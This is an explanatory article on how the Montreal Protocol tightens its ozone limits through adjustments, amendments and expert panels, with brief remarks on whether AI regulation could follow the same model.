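# How the Montreal Protocol tightened itself, and whether AI rules could do the same

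## The ozone problem and the 1987 treaty

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed it when it was adopted on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. Every party (a state or bloc that has ratified the treaty) must keep its production and consumption of the listed chemicals, called controlled substances, under a ceiling that drops on set dates. The 1987 list had eight chemicals. Five were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids, and three were halons, used to put out fires in computer rooms, aircraft engines and military equipment.

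The negotiators knew that their first limits were provisional, and they let the parties lower them, based on reports from expert panels, through decisions that bind every party without new ratification. Some people want rules for artificial intelligence that tighten in the same way, by a settled procedure, as AI systems become more capable. Whether such rules could keep up with AI depends on why the procedure worked for ozone and how many of those reasons also apply to AI.

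### Chlorine, bromine and ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen whose molecules have three atoms instead of two. About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground and ends at about 50. If all the ozone in the atmosphere were brought down to the surface, it would form a layer only about three millimetres thick, according to *20 Questions and Answers*, a primer from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). That small amount absorbs most of the Sun's UV-B radiation, the part of ultraviolet light that raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts, weakens the immune system and damages crops.

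Industry valued CFCs because they react with almost nothing. This also makes them dangerous, because they do not break down in the lower atmosphere and rain does not wash them out. They accumulate until air currents carry them into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them and free their chlorine. The chlorine then goes through a repeating cycle of two reactions.

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

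ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which forms an ordinary oxygen molecule and releases the chlorine atom. The net effect is that an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom become two molecules of ordinary oxygen. A single chlorine atom can repeat this cycle thousands of times before it reacts with some other gas and forms a compound that does not destroy ozone.

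Ozone destruction is faster over the poles. Clouds form there in the extreme cold of winter, and the harmless chlorine compounds turn back into chlorine monoxide on the cloud surfaces. When sunlight returns in late winter, chlorine monoxide reacts with itself and with bromine monoxide in two further cycles, which can destroy 2 to 3 per cent of the ozone per day. This is why the worst losses occur over Antarctica in spring, far from where people used the chemicals.

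Halons carry bromine, which also destroys ozone. About 150 times more chlorine than bromine enters the stratosphere, but each bromine atom is about 60 times as effective at destroying ozone, so a few tonnes of halon can do as much damage as many tonnes of CFC.

The damage is also slow to end. A gas's atmospheric lifetime is the time natural processes take to remove or convert about 63 per cent of it, and UNEP gives lifetimes of about one year to 100 years for the main ozone-depleting gases. If a gas has a 100-year lifetime, roughly 61 per cent of what escapes today will still be in the air in 50 years. Chemicals also spend time inside cooling systems and foam panels before they leak. Worldwide emissions peaked in 1987. The amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere peaked about a decade later, and at the end of 2022 it was only 18 per cent below that peak. The air in 2020 held only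 2.8 per cent less CFC-12, one of the two most common CFCs, than it did in 1993.

Recovery therefore takes most of a century. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. A single year is poor evidence for or against recovery, because the weather over Antarctica affects how much ozone is lost. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), a news report on American government measurements. NOAA (2026),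 the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, attributed the greater loss to the weather and said long-term recovery was still on track.

### From the warning to the treaty

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. Their evidence came from laboratory chemistry and calculation, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. They received a share of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

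Governments took eleven years to produce a treaty, and the first one set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. In the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985, states agreed to cooperate on observation, research and the exchange of information, and committed in general terms to take "appropriate measures". In May 1985 UNEP's governing council started the process of convening a conference to negotiate limits.

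Scientists discovered the ozone hole in the same year. They had not expected ozone over Antarctica to fall far below its former level each spring. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, name man-made ozone-depleting chemicals as the primary cause. That is now the settled view, but it took a few years of measurement to establish, and the diplomats did not wait for the result. Fifty-five states and the European Economic Community met in Montreal from 14 to 16 September 1987, with the CFC industry's associations and Greenpeace as observers, and adopted the protocol on the last day. Its preamble describes the controls as "precautionary measures".

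To take effect on January 1, 1989, the protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states or blocs that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. Small countries therefore could not bring it into force without the large consumers.

### The limits of 1987

UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) puts the CFCs in one group and the halons in another, and sets a separate schedule of dated ceilings for each. The ceilings are percentages of what a party produced and consumed in a base year, which for developed countries was 1986.

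| Chemicals | Ceiling, as a share of the base year | Starts | Starts for qualifying developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 100% | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Halons | 100% | January 1992 | January 2002 |
| CFCs | 80% | July 1993 | July 2003 |
| CFCs | 50% | July 1998 | July 2008 |

The treaty froze halons but required no cuts to them. The deadline for halving CFCs was a compromise. A UNEP negotiating draft still left it undecided, at either eight or ten years after entry into force, and the final treaty set it at nine and a half.

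The limits on production were slightly looser than those on consumption. A party could exceed its production ceiling by up to 10 per cent of its 1986 production, or 15 per cent from 1998, to supply developing countries or to replace output from a factory closing in another party's territory.

### Consumption and calculated levels

In the treaty, consumption has a narrow meaning:

consumption = production + imports − exports

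This measures supply, so a tonne of CFC counts in the year when a country makes or imports it, even if it then sits in a cooling system for twenty years. Governments can get the figures from customs offices and a fairly small number of chemical plants, but they could not count leaks from millions of appliances.

The ceilings apply to each group's calculated level, which is the sum of each chemical's tonnage multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP). A chemical's ODP is the amount of ozone that a kilogram of it destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11, whose ODP is 1 by definition. The 1987 list gave CFC-115 an ODP of 0.6 and halon-1301 an ODP of 10.

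Take an invented country that has no chemical plants of its own, so that only the limits on consumption matter to it. In 1986 its figures, in tonnes, are these:

| Chemical | Imports | Exports | Consumption | ODP | Calculated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1,100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| CFC-115 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0.6 | 300 |
| Halon-1301 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10.0 | 200 |

The country's calculated level is 1,300 for CFCs and 200 for halons, although it uses 75 times as much CFC as halon by weight. From July 1993 its CFC ceiling is 80 per cent of 1,300, or 1,040, so it has to save 260. It could give up 260 tonnes of CFC-11, or about 433 tonnes of CFC-115, because each tonne of CFC-115 counts for only 0.6. It could also combine the two, for instance by giving up 200 tonnes of CFC-11 and 100 tonnes of CFC-115. The government can choose, and a sensible one would start with the uses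 that were cheapest to replace. In July 1998 the ceiling falls to 650, and the country has less choice because it would have to cut CFC-11 to 650 tonnes even if it gave up CFC-115 entirely.

A country could not use cuts in one group to offset use in the other. If it gave up halon-1301 altogether, its CFC ceiling would stay the same. It could substitute one halon for another, just as it could with CFCs, so it could replace three tonnes of halon-1301 with ten tonnes of halon-1211, which had an ODP of 3.

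A group limit of this kind makes compliance cheaper, and it probably made the treaty easier to sign. But the protection it provides depends on the accuracy of the ODP values. These come from computer models that compare the effects of continuous emission, so a swap between chemicals that leaves the weighted total unchanged may still change ozone loss in a particular decade. If 0.6 was too high for CFC-115, a country that cut CFC-115 instead of CFC-11 received credit for more protection than it delivered. UNEP notes that some current scientific values differ from those in the treaty.

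### Developing countries and outsiders

Article 5 of the protocol let developing countries delay each step of the schedule by ten years if their calculated consumption of controlled substances was, and remained, below 0.3 kilograms per person a year. These countries were called Article 5 parties. For a country of 50 million people, the limit came to 15,000 tonnes a year. After the delay, each country's cuts would be measured from its average consumption for 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower.

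The argument for this was fairness, since rich countries had done most of the emitting and poor ones were only beginning to buy refrigerators. But because the base years lay in the future, a country that let its use grow until 1997 would get a higher limit afterwards. The parties also made a vague promise to "facilitate" access to substitutes and the provision of aid, with no sum attached. China took part in the Montreal conference and India attended as an observer, but neither is among the 46 signatories in the treaty text published by the British government's printer, HMSO, as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

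A country that stayed out faced restrictions on trade. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, every party had to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties. From 1993, Article 5 parties could not export them to non-parties. Other parties could, but those exports now counted against their own consumption limits. The parties were also to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of them from non-parties. They were to study whether they could do the same for goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC-113.

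These rules stopped manufacturers from escaping the limits by moving a plant to a country outside the treaty and shipping the output back. They also made staying out less attractive with each new ratification, which shrank the market open to non-parties. A non-party could still trade if a meeting of the parties found that it complied fully with the controls and had the data to prove it, so the rules penalized countries for failing to limit the chemicals rather than for not signing.

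### Numbers that the parties expected to change

The protocol's preamble names the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the ultimate objective, but its schedule required only a halving of CFCs and a freeze on halons. Halving was not enough to stop a long-lived gas from building up. If the world emits one unit a year of a gas with a 100-year lifetime for 30 years, the air then holds about 26 units, and natural processes remove about a quarter of a unit a year. If emissions then fall to half a unit a year, the amount in the air still rises, at about a third of the old rate. Holding it steady would require cutting emissions by about three-quarters.

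Parts of the text were unfinished. In the Final Act the ODP of halon-2402 is listed as "to be determined", and a note under the list describes all the values as estimates that the parties will review and revise periodically. By the time HMSO printed the treaty in March 1990, the entry was 6.0. The parties could also cancel the 50 per cent cut by a two-thirds vote if those in favour represented two-thirds of the parties' total consumption of CFCs. At the adoption, the Soviet delegate called for the parties to amend and correct several articles at their first meeting, to make the protocol more flexible.

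The protocol required the parties to assess its controls beginning in 1990, and at least every four years after that, in light of current science, technology and economics. They had to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. The first assessment was therefore due while the limit on CFCs was still a freeze, before any party had to make cuts.

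## Adjustment by decision and amendment by ratification

The assessment due in 1990 could lead straight to new limits because Article 2 of the protocol lets the parties act on expert reports in two ways. An adjustment changes the limits or ODPs of chemicals already on the list and needs no ratification. An amendment changes the text of the treaty, for instance to add a chemical, and binds only the parties that ratify it. The Meeting of the Parties, the yearly conference of member states, decides on both.

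### The steps of an adjustment

Paragraph 9 of Article 2 in the consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets out the whole adjustment procedure. It starts with the regular expert assessments that Article 6 requires, and the parties must base their decision on them. The experts have no vote and do not have to recommend a particular change, but a government that wants a new limit needs an assessment to cite.

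The parties can change a chemical's ODP. In 1995 they lowered the value for methyl bromide, a fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. A 2016 amendment also lets them change the global warming potentials listed in the treaty, which compare the heat a gas traps with the heat carbon dioxide traps. Most importantly, they can change the size and dates of the cuts in the control schedule.

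Changing a chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) may affect its limits less than it seems. The 1995 change to methyl bromide's ODP left every country's permitted tonnage the same, because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group. If a country had used 100 tonnes in its base year, its base level fell from 70 to 60 ODP tonnes, but each tonne it used afterwards also counted for 0.6 instead of 0.7, so a cut of a quarter still left it 75 tonnes. In a group with several chemicals, a new ODP would change how much of one a country could substitute for another.

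The treaty's secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. After that, the proposal's numbers are easier to change than its subject. Under the rules of procedure in UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003), delegates can propose changes up to the day before the debate, or on the day itself if the president of the meeting allows it.

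The parties must make every effort to reach consensus, which in UN practice means that no party formally objects. If they cannot, they may vote as a last resort. The adjustment then needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the developed ones.

The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records as its depositary, then notifies every party. Unless the parties have chosen another date, the adjustment takes effect six months after the notice. The parties adopted the most recent adjustment in Quito on 9 November 2018, the notice in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) is dated 21 December, and the new rules took effect on 21 June 2019.

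A government cannot decline an adjustment. Article 18 of the protocol rules out reservations, so a party that will not accept an adjustment has to leave the protocol, which it can do only after four years under the controls. Withdrawal takes a year, so a state that gave notice on the day of the decision would normally still spend some months under the new rules. After leaving, it would face the trade restrictions on non-parties.

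The parties can also use an adjustment to loosen a rule. Countries may keep small quantities of HCFCs, the first replacements for CFCs, for a few uses after the main phase-out date. The Quito adjustment added three uses: fire-protection equipment, the manufacture of rocket engines and sprays for treating burns.

### What needs an amendment

Paragraph 9 covers only chemicals already in the treaty's annexes. To add one, the parties must use paragraph 10, which refers them to Article 9 of the 1985 Vienna Convention. The early steps are much the same: six months' notice, an effort at consensus, and a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. But each government must then ratify the result, which in many countries requires parliamentary approval. Under Article 9, an amendment to a protocol takes effect 90 days after two-thirds of its parties have ratified it, unless the protocol provides otherwise.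 The parties have always set the threshold at 20 ratifications instead. *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on environmental negotiations, gives that figure for the latest amendment.

An amendment with 20 ratifications is in force only among the countries that have ratified it. Later adjustments to the limits on chemicals it added also bind only those countries, since a state that never accepted limits on a chemical has none to adjust.

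The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) sets out changes that an adjustment could not have made. The amendment added new groups of chemicals, set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs, widened the duty to report data and changed the voting rule for adjustments. It also put pressure on governments to ratify, because a state now counted as a non-party under the trade rules for any chemical whose controls it had not accepted, even if it belonged to the protocol in every other respect. A government that ratified the 1987 treaty but not the amendment could therefore lose access to the newly controlled chemicals.

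The London meeting also removed a loose end. In the 1987 text, paragraph 10(a) sent the parties to the Vienna Convention's amendment procedure, with its ratifications, but under paragraph 10(b) a decision to add a chemical became effective once two-thirds of the parties present and voting had accepted it. The two did not fit together. One could read 10(b) to mean that a vote alone could put limits on a new chemical, even for a state that had voted against them. The parties deleted it. The amendment contains no reason for this, but the result is clear enough: states accept in advance that a meeting may tighten limits on chemicals they have already agreed to control, and each keeps its own decision about new ones. (The current paragraph 10 has a part (b), but this is an old item about control measures under a new letter.)

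### Voting rules and the votes that never happened

The 1987 rule for adjustments required the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those in favour had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The United States, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union consumed most of the world's CFCs, so even a large majority of poor countries could not have passed an adjustment that these heavy users opposed. The heavy users could not have passed one alone either, because they also needed two-thirds of the votes.

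In London the parties replaced the consumption test with the two separate majorities. Suppose 80 developing and 40 developed countries vote. The developing countries alone could supply the two-thirds majority of 80 votes, but a proposal fails even with 100 votes in favour if the 20 against are all from developed countries, because the 20 developed countries in favour are only half of their group. The new rule gave developing countries a real veto of their own and left developed countries with one that a fairly small group could use. The EU can cast the votes of all its member states, now 27, which are roughly half of the developed countries.

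Changing the voting rule required an amendment, so the new rule at first applied only to states that had ratified it. When the parties met in Copenhagen in November 1992, the London Amendment had been in force for three months, and many of them had not yet accepted it. A contested vote would have raised the question of which voting rule applied to which states, but the parties reached consensus and did not have to settle it.

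In almost four decades, the parties have never had to use the majority rules, either for adjustments or for anything else. In July 2026 they were deadlocked over who should sit on the committee that examines non-compliance, and the head of the secretariat hoped they could avoid a vote, "which would be a first under the Montreal Protocol", according to IISD's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). They filled the seats by acclamation the next day.

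### How long each kind of change takes

The parties have adopted seven sets of adjustments and five amendments. In the table below, the delay is the number of days from adoption to entry into force.

| Meeting | Kind | Adopted | In force | Delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Adjustment | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 251 |
| London | Amendment | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 773 |
| Copenhagen | Adjustment | 25 November 1992 | 23 September 1993 | 302 |
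| Copenhagen | Amendment | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | 566 |
| Vienna | Adjustment | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 242 |
| Montreal | Adjustment | 17 September 1997 | 4 June 1998 | 260 |
| Montreal | Amendment | 17 September 1997 | 10 November 1999 | 784 |
| Beijing | Adjustment | 3 December 1999 | 28 July 2000 | 238 |
| Beijing | Amendment | 3 December 1999 | 25 February 2002 | 815 |
| Montreal | Adjustment | 21 September 2007 | 14 May 2008 | 236 |
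| Kigali | Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 808 |
| Quito | Adjustment | 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | 224 |

On average, an adjustment took 250 days (a little over eight months) and an amendment took 749 days (about two years). Most of the variation among adjustments comes from how long the depositary took to send its notice, which starts the six-month period. The notice went out six weeks after the Quito meeting and about four months after the Copenhagen meeting.

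The averages make amendments look faster than they were, because an adjustment takes effect for every party at once, while an amendment first takes effect only for the parties that have already ratified it. By the end of July 1993, three years after the London meeting, 65 parties had ratified its amendment, according to an early edition of the treaty handbook, *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*. In July 2026 the Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, had 173 ratifications out of a possible 198, and IISD reports that it took effect for Azerbaijan only that year. Parts of an amendment can also start later than the rest. The Irish Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019) excludes Kigali's changes to the trade rules from the 2019 start, and those changes were set for 2033 at the earliest.

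Including the six months' notice before the meeting, an adjustment takes about 14 months to go from formal proposal to binding limit, and an amendment takes about two and a half years to bind its first ratifiers. These figures exclude the time experts need to write the assessment and governments need to agree on a proposal. The parties can shorten the six-month wait before an adjustment takes effect by writing an earlier date into the decision. AI rules that used the same steps would take roughly as long.

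The parties have made no adjustment since 2018, and the Ozone Secretariat mentions none in its account of the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, where the parties adopted 22 decisions.

### How a new limit reaches a factory

Adjustments save governments the work of ratification, but countries still have to change their domestic rules, because the protocol binds states and a chemical company answers to its own country's law. Global Affairs Canada's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019) lists the Quito adjustments in Canada's treaty series as entering into force for Canada on 21 June 2019, the same date as for everyone else. For the Kigali Amendment, by contrast, Ireland had to deposit an instrument of ratification, which it did on 12 March 2018. Before the European Community could join the London Amendment, it needed a Commission proposal, opinions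 from the European Parliament and an advisory committee, and finally the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991), which came almost a year and a half after the London meeting.

The United States wrote the link to adjustments into Title VI of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990 and which has its own phase-out schedule for ozone-depleting chemicals. Section 606 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to adopt a faster schedule in any of three situations: if current science suggests that one may be necessary to protect health and the environment, if the availability of substitutes makes one practicable, or if the parties modify the protocol to control a chemical more rapidly than American law does. The third condition leaves the agency much less room for judgement than the first two, because anyone can check whether it has been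 met. Any person can also petition the EPA to act, and the agency has 180 days to answer.

The act's definition of the protocol follows the treaty's own distinction. It includes adjustments that the parties have adopted, but amendments only once they have entered into force. Congress thus accepted in advance that future adjustments would trigger domestic rules.

The EPA applies the schedule through allowances. Each firm that made or imported a chemical in the base year receives allowances for a certain number of kilograms, and when the national ceiling falls, the agency cuts everyone's allowances in proportion. The 1990 act set 2000 as the end date for most CFC production. After the parties moved the date earlier in Copenhagen in November 1992, the EPA issued a rule in December 1993 that changed it to 1996. Firms knew the change was coming, but the agency had to publish a proposal and take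 comments first, so it issued the final rule about a year after the Copenhagen decision and some eleven weeks after the adjustment took effect internationally.

The arrangement has limits. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the parties' decisions on exemptions, as distinct from the treaty and its adjustments, were not law that American courts could enforce. Section 606 also did not apply to HFCs, which do almost no harm to ozone. The United States needed a new statute for them, which it passed in 2020, and it ratified the Kigali Amendment only in 2022, six years after the amendment was adopted.

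The EU uses regulations, which apply directly to firms in every member state without national legislation. Five weeks after the Copenhagen meeting in 1992, the Community adopted a regulation that required CFC production to end a year earlier than the treaty did. Article 2 allows any party to take stricter measures. The regulation in force today, (EU) 2024/590, bans most production, trade and use of ozone-depleting substances and lists exemptions. The Commission can change some details of the exemptions by delegated act. When European law is already stricter than the treaty, an adjustment may change nothing for a European firm.

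### Consent to limits that nobody ratified

Lawyers have argued about whether a conference should be able to bind states in this way, because treaties normally rest on consent. Under Article 40 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (not the ozone convention), an amendment does not bind a party that stays out of it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. An adjustment binds even states that opposed it, abstained or were absent. According to UNEP's handbook, decisions require a quorum of two-thirds of the parties, which is now 132 of 198. If all 132 voted, 88 votes in favour would be enough, provided they included a majority of both the developing and the developed countries voting. Fewer than half of the parties could therefore, in principle, set a limit for all of them.

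The usual answer is that states consented to adjustments when they ratified a treaty containing paragraph 9. *Autonomous Institutional Arrangements in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein, 2000) examines the conferences that run such treaties and their powers. Its harder cases are decisions for which the treaty gives no clear authority. The power to make adjustments is in the treaty's text, so the objection that states did not consent probably fails as a matter of strict law.

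Daniel Bodansky's *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (1999) distinguishes general consent, which a state gives once to a system for making rules, from specific consent, which it gives to each rule. General consent can become a weak basis for later rules. A state that joined the ozone treaty in 1988 agreed to halve its CFCs by 1998 but faced a near-total ban from 1996. The government that signed might have left office by then, and the parliament that approved the treaty never voted on the ban. Bodansky argued that as international bodies gain authority, their legitimacy will have to rest on more than the original consent, and he considered what public participation and expertise could contribute.

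Paragraph 9 meets that standard fairly well. The power covers a short list of chemicals, the preamble stated that elimination was the ultimate objective, and the parties need an assessment before they act. A state that joined in 1988 could not have known the date of the ban, but it could hardly have been surprised by the direction. The argument would be weaker for a treaty that let its members set limits on a wide, loosely defined field.

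Jutta Brunnée's *COPing with Consent* (2002) put more weight on how the parties arrive at their rules. States take part in years of discussion before a conference decides anything, and she thought this was a large part of why they treat the result as binding, whatever its formal status. The consensus record supports her, but no state has ever had to obey an adjustment it voted against, so the central question of whether states would do so is untested.

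The possibility of a vote may explain that record, because a government that knows it can lose has a reason to settle. Or the parties may only ever have adopted what everyone could accept, in which case the power to overrule a minority has mattered little. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Even if the second is right, the procedure saved a great deal of time by avoiding ratification, which may take a government ten years even when it has no objection to the rule, as the 25 parties still outside the Kigali Amendment show.

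Other treaties make changes quickly and let states opt out. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, a party has 90 days to enter a reservation when the members add a species to the main lists. The Montreal Protocol uses a version of this only for a minor purpose, the lists of products that parties may not import from non-parties, which bind only the "Parties that have not objected". An opt-out respects consent and avoids the wait for ratification, but the states with the most to lose from a rule are the most likely to use it. For CFCs, a single large producer outside the limits could have supplied buyers in other countries that had opted out. The International Whaling Commission has had this problem since it voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected within the time allowed and has hunted minke whales commercially under that objection since 1993.

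## The scientific, environmental and technology assessment panels

An adjustment must rest on an expert assessment under Article 6 of the protocol. The text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* requires governments to make these assessments at least every four years, using information from experts. Governments choose the members of the expert panels and decide what they study. Each panel must report its conclusions through the Secretariat within a year of being convened.

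In UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999), the panels reviewed their first ten years and wrote that this arrangement had separated assessment from political decisions. The separation is incomplete because governments choose both the questions and the experts. The *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026), from IISD's Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reports that in July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the panels for more information on nitrous oxide, which destroys ozone but has no limit under the protocol, and then withdrew the proposal.

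### Four panels become three

At their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, the parties endorsed four panels, for science, environmental effects, economics and technology. Their terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, set out the work chapter by chapter. The scientific panel had to cover polar ozone, global trends and model predictions, in chapters of 50 to 100 pages. The environmental panel had to write much shorter chapters on human health, plants, aquatic life, air quality near the ground and damage to materials. The economic panel had to compare policy scenarios and work out how financial help and technology transfers would change the cost of cutting CFCs. The technical panel had to treat each group of uses separately: refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and sterilants, and halons.

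The parties asked the technical panel to explore every option for phasing out the controlled chemicals, although the schedule they had signed only required them to halve CFCs and freeze halons. A panel with a narrower brief might have reported only whether industry could meet the 1998 deadline.

The panels had at most about four months after Helsinki to deliver their reports. These were due ten months before the parties' second meeting, which took place in London at the end of June 1990, so the deadline fell around the end of August 1989. A combined report had to reach governments eight months before the meeting, by the end of October, two months before the deadline for proposing an adjustment. The experts probably managed this because they had already started. UNEP dates the panels' reports from 1988.

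A working group of the parties had to combine the four reports and draft recommendations. The experts therefore reported only their findings, which government delegates turned into policy proposals.

After 1990 the parties merged the technical and economic panels into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), perhaps because the cost of giving up a chemical depends on which substitutes exist.

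### Members, nominations and travel money

The scientific panel has the least fixed membership of the three. As of 1999, its four co-chairs planned each assessment with an international steering group and recruited a new set of authors, who drew on data from researchers around the world. The environmental panel had 25 standing members, most of them scientists at universities and research institutes who studied how light affects living things and chemical reactions.

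TEAP is much larger because it has standing committees for the different uses of the chemicals. There are now five, which deal with fire suppression, foams, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. More than 150 volunteers serve on the panel and these committees. In 1999 the panel itself had 23 members from 17 countries.

Governments nominate the experts, using a standard form and a published list of the skills that TEAP lacks. The parties have agreed that nominations should take account of geographical and gender balance. The Meeting of the Parties appoints the members of TEAP and the co-chairs of its committees, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). Each committee's co-chairs appoint its ordinary members from the nominees in consultation with TEAP, at any time of year and without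 a vote or decision by governments.

The Secretariat pays the travel costs of experts from developing countries. Other experts have to find their own money, often from their governments, so membership is easier for those whose employers will pay. TEAP told delegates in July 2026 that having to find this money was a problem.

The terms of nine TEAP members and 67 committee members expire at the end of 2026. Of those 67, 38 sit on the refrigeration committee, which has about 40 members. Most can return if the parties or the co-chairs reappoint them, and some experts stay for decades. Suely Carvalho of Brazil and Lambert Kuijpers of the Netherlands both worked on the 1999 synthesis, and both have terms that end in 2026. Long-serving members remember how earlier estimates turned out, but they leave fewer places for newcomers. TEAP has asked governments to help it find a better balance of age,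 region and gender.

### Checking and combining the reports

In 1999 the scientific panel had the most thorough review. Several outside scientists commented on each draft chapter by mail, and the panel then met for a week to agree on every chapter's conclusions and finish the summary for ministers. In the environmental panel, chapter authors reviewed each other's work before sending the draft to outside scientists. The technology panel, TEAP, produced the findings that could cost companies the most money. Its committees sent most of their reports to the wider technical community, but TEAP reviewed its own reports, which included summaries of the committees' work, internally, so its final product had the least outside review of the three.

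By then the experts were also combining the reports, a job the 1989 plan had given to governments. A team of ten wrote the 1999 synthesis. Five came from universities and research institutes, two from American government agencies, two from international organisations and one from a consultancy. None worked for a chemical company, although industry experts sat on the committees whose findings the team was summarising. For each possible further measure, the team set out how the atmosphere would respond and whether the measure was technically and economically feasible, so governments could consider both together.

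### What a cut does to the atmosphere

The scientific panel answers the first of these questions with scenarios. A scenario is an assumed course of future production and emissions, from which a computer model calculates how much chlorine and bromine will reach the stratosphere and how much ozone they will destroy. The recovery dates in the 2022 assessment, for example, assume that current policies stay in place.

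A much simpler model with one gas shows what the parties learn from this. Each year the amount of the gas in the air changes as follows:

change = emissions − (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

In the earlier example, the gas has a 100-year lifetime, and the air holds 26 units of it after 30 years of emissions at one unit a year. The parties are considering four schedules.

| Schedule | In the air after 50 years | In the air after 100 years |
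|---|---|---|
| Freeze emissions at today's level | 55 | 73 |
| Halve emissions now | 35 | 41 |
| End emissions in ten years | 22 | 13 |
| End emissions now | 16 | 10 |

Halving emissions at once looks like the bolder step for the first few years, but ending them completely ten years later leaves much less gas in the air within half a century. Even so, stopping ten years late leaves about 40 per cent more of the gas in the air on every later date than stopping immediately would. Experts can calculate that figure, but governments have to decide whether it justifies closing factories ten years early.

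The real models are far harder to build. They track many gases with different lifetimes, weight bromine more heavily than chlorine, and simulate the winds and the polar chemistry. They also need estimates of how much gas will leak from equipment already in use.

The environmental panel assesses the harm caused by ozone loss, including how much that harm grows as ozone declines. Research before 1987 had already found that a given percentage loss of ozone raises harms such as skin cancer by a larger percentage. A small difference between two schedules in the scientists' tables can therefore mean a larger difference in illness.

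### Which cuts are feasible

TEAP judges feasibility use by use, because a chemical that is easy to replace in one product may be very hard to replace in another. In July 2026 it told delegates that foam makers were moving successfully to gases that warm the climate less, though many developing countries still used an older gas, HFC-245fa, because the replacements cost more. Inhalers with a new propellant had just gone on sale in Britain, but the committee covering inhalers warned that small price rises could put them beyond the reach of patients in poorer countries. The refrigeration committee said that no refrigerant was ideal and that any choice meant trading off safety, performance, cost and environmental effect.

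Aviation had the worst prospects. Aircraft still rely on halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds, and the designs now in production will need it for at least another 50 years. The committee expects supplies to run out in about 2035, give or take four years. A substitute called 2-BTP exists, but regulators may class it as one of the PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds that many governments want to restrict because some persist in the environment and are toxic. Aircraft makers and airlines won't commit to 2-BTP unless they can be sure of using it for 12 to 25 years. Whether aircraft can stop using halon therefore depends as much on what companies expect regulators to do as on chemistry.

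Only people close to the trade are likely to know such things, which is the main reason TEAP needs members from industry. In May 2026 its list of missing skills included aircraft maintenance, halon recycling, fire protection in nuclear power plants, making inhaler propellants, and producing polystyrene foam in India and China. A university chemist can say whether a substitute works in a laboratory, but someone who runs a foam plant knows what the new gas does to the product and how long it takes to refit the line. Firms may also find it harder to dismiss a conclusion that their own engineers helped to write. The same may be true of AI companies if an international panel on AI ever judges their safeguards.

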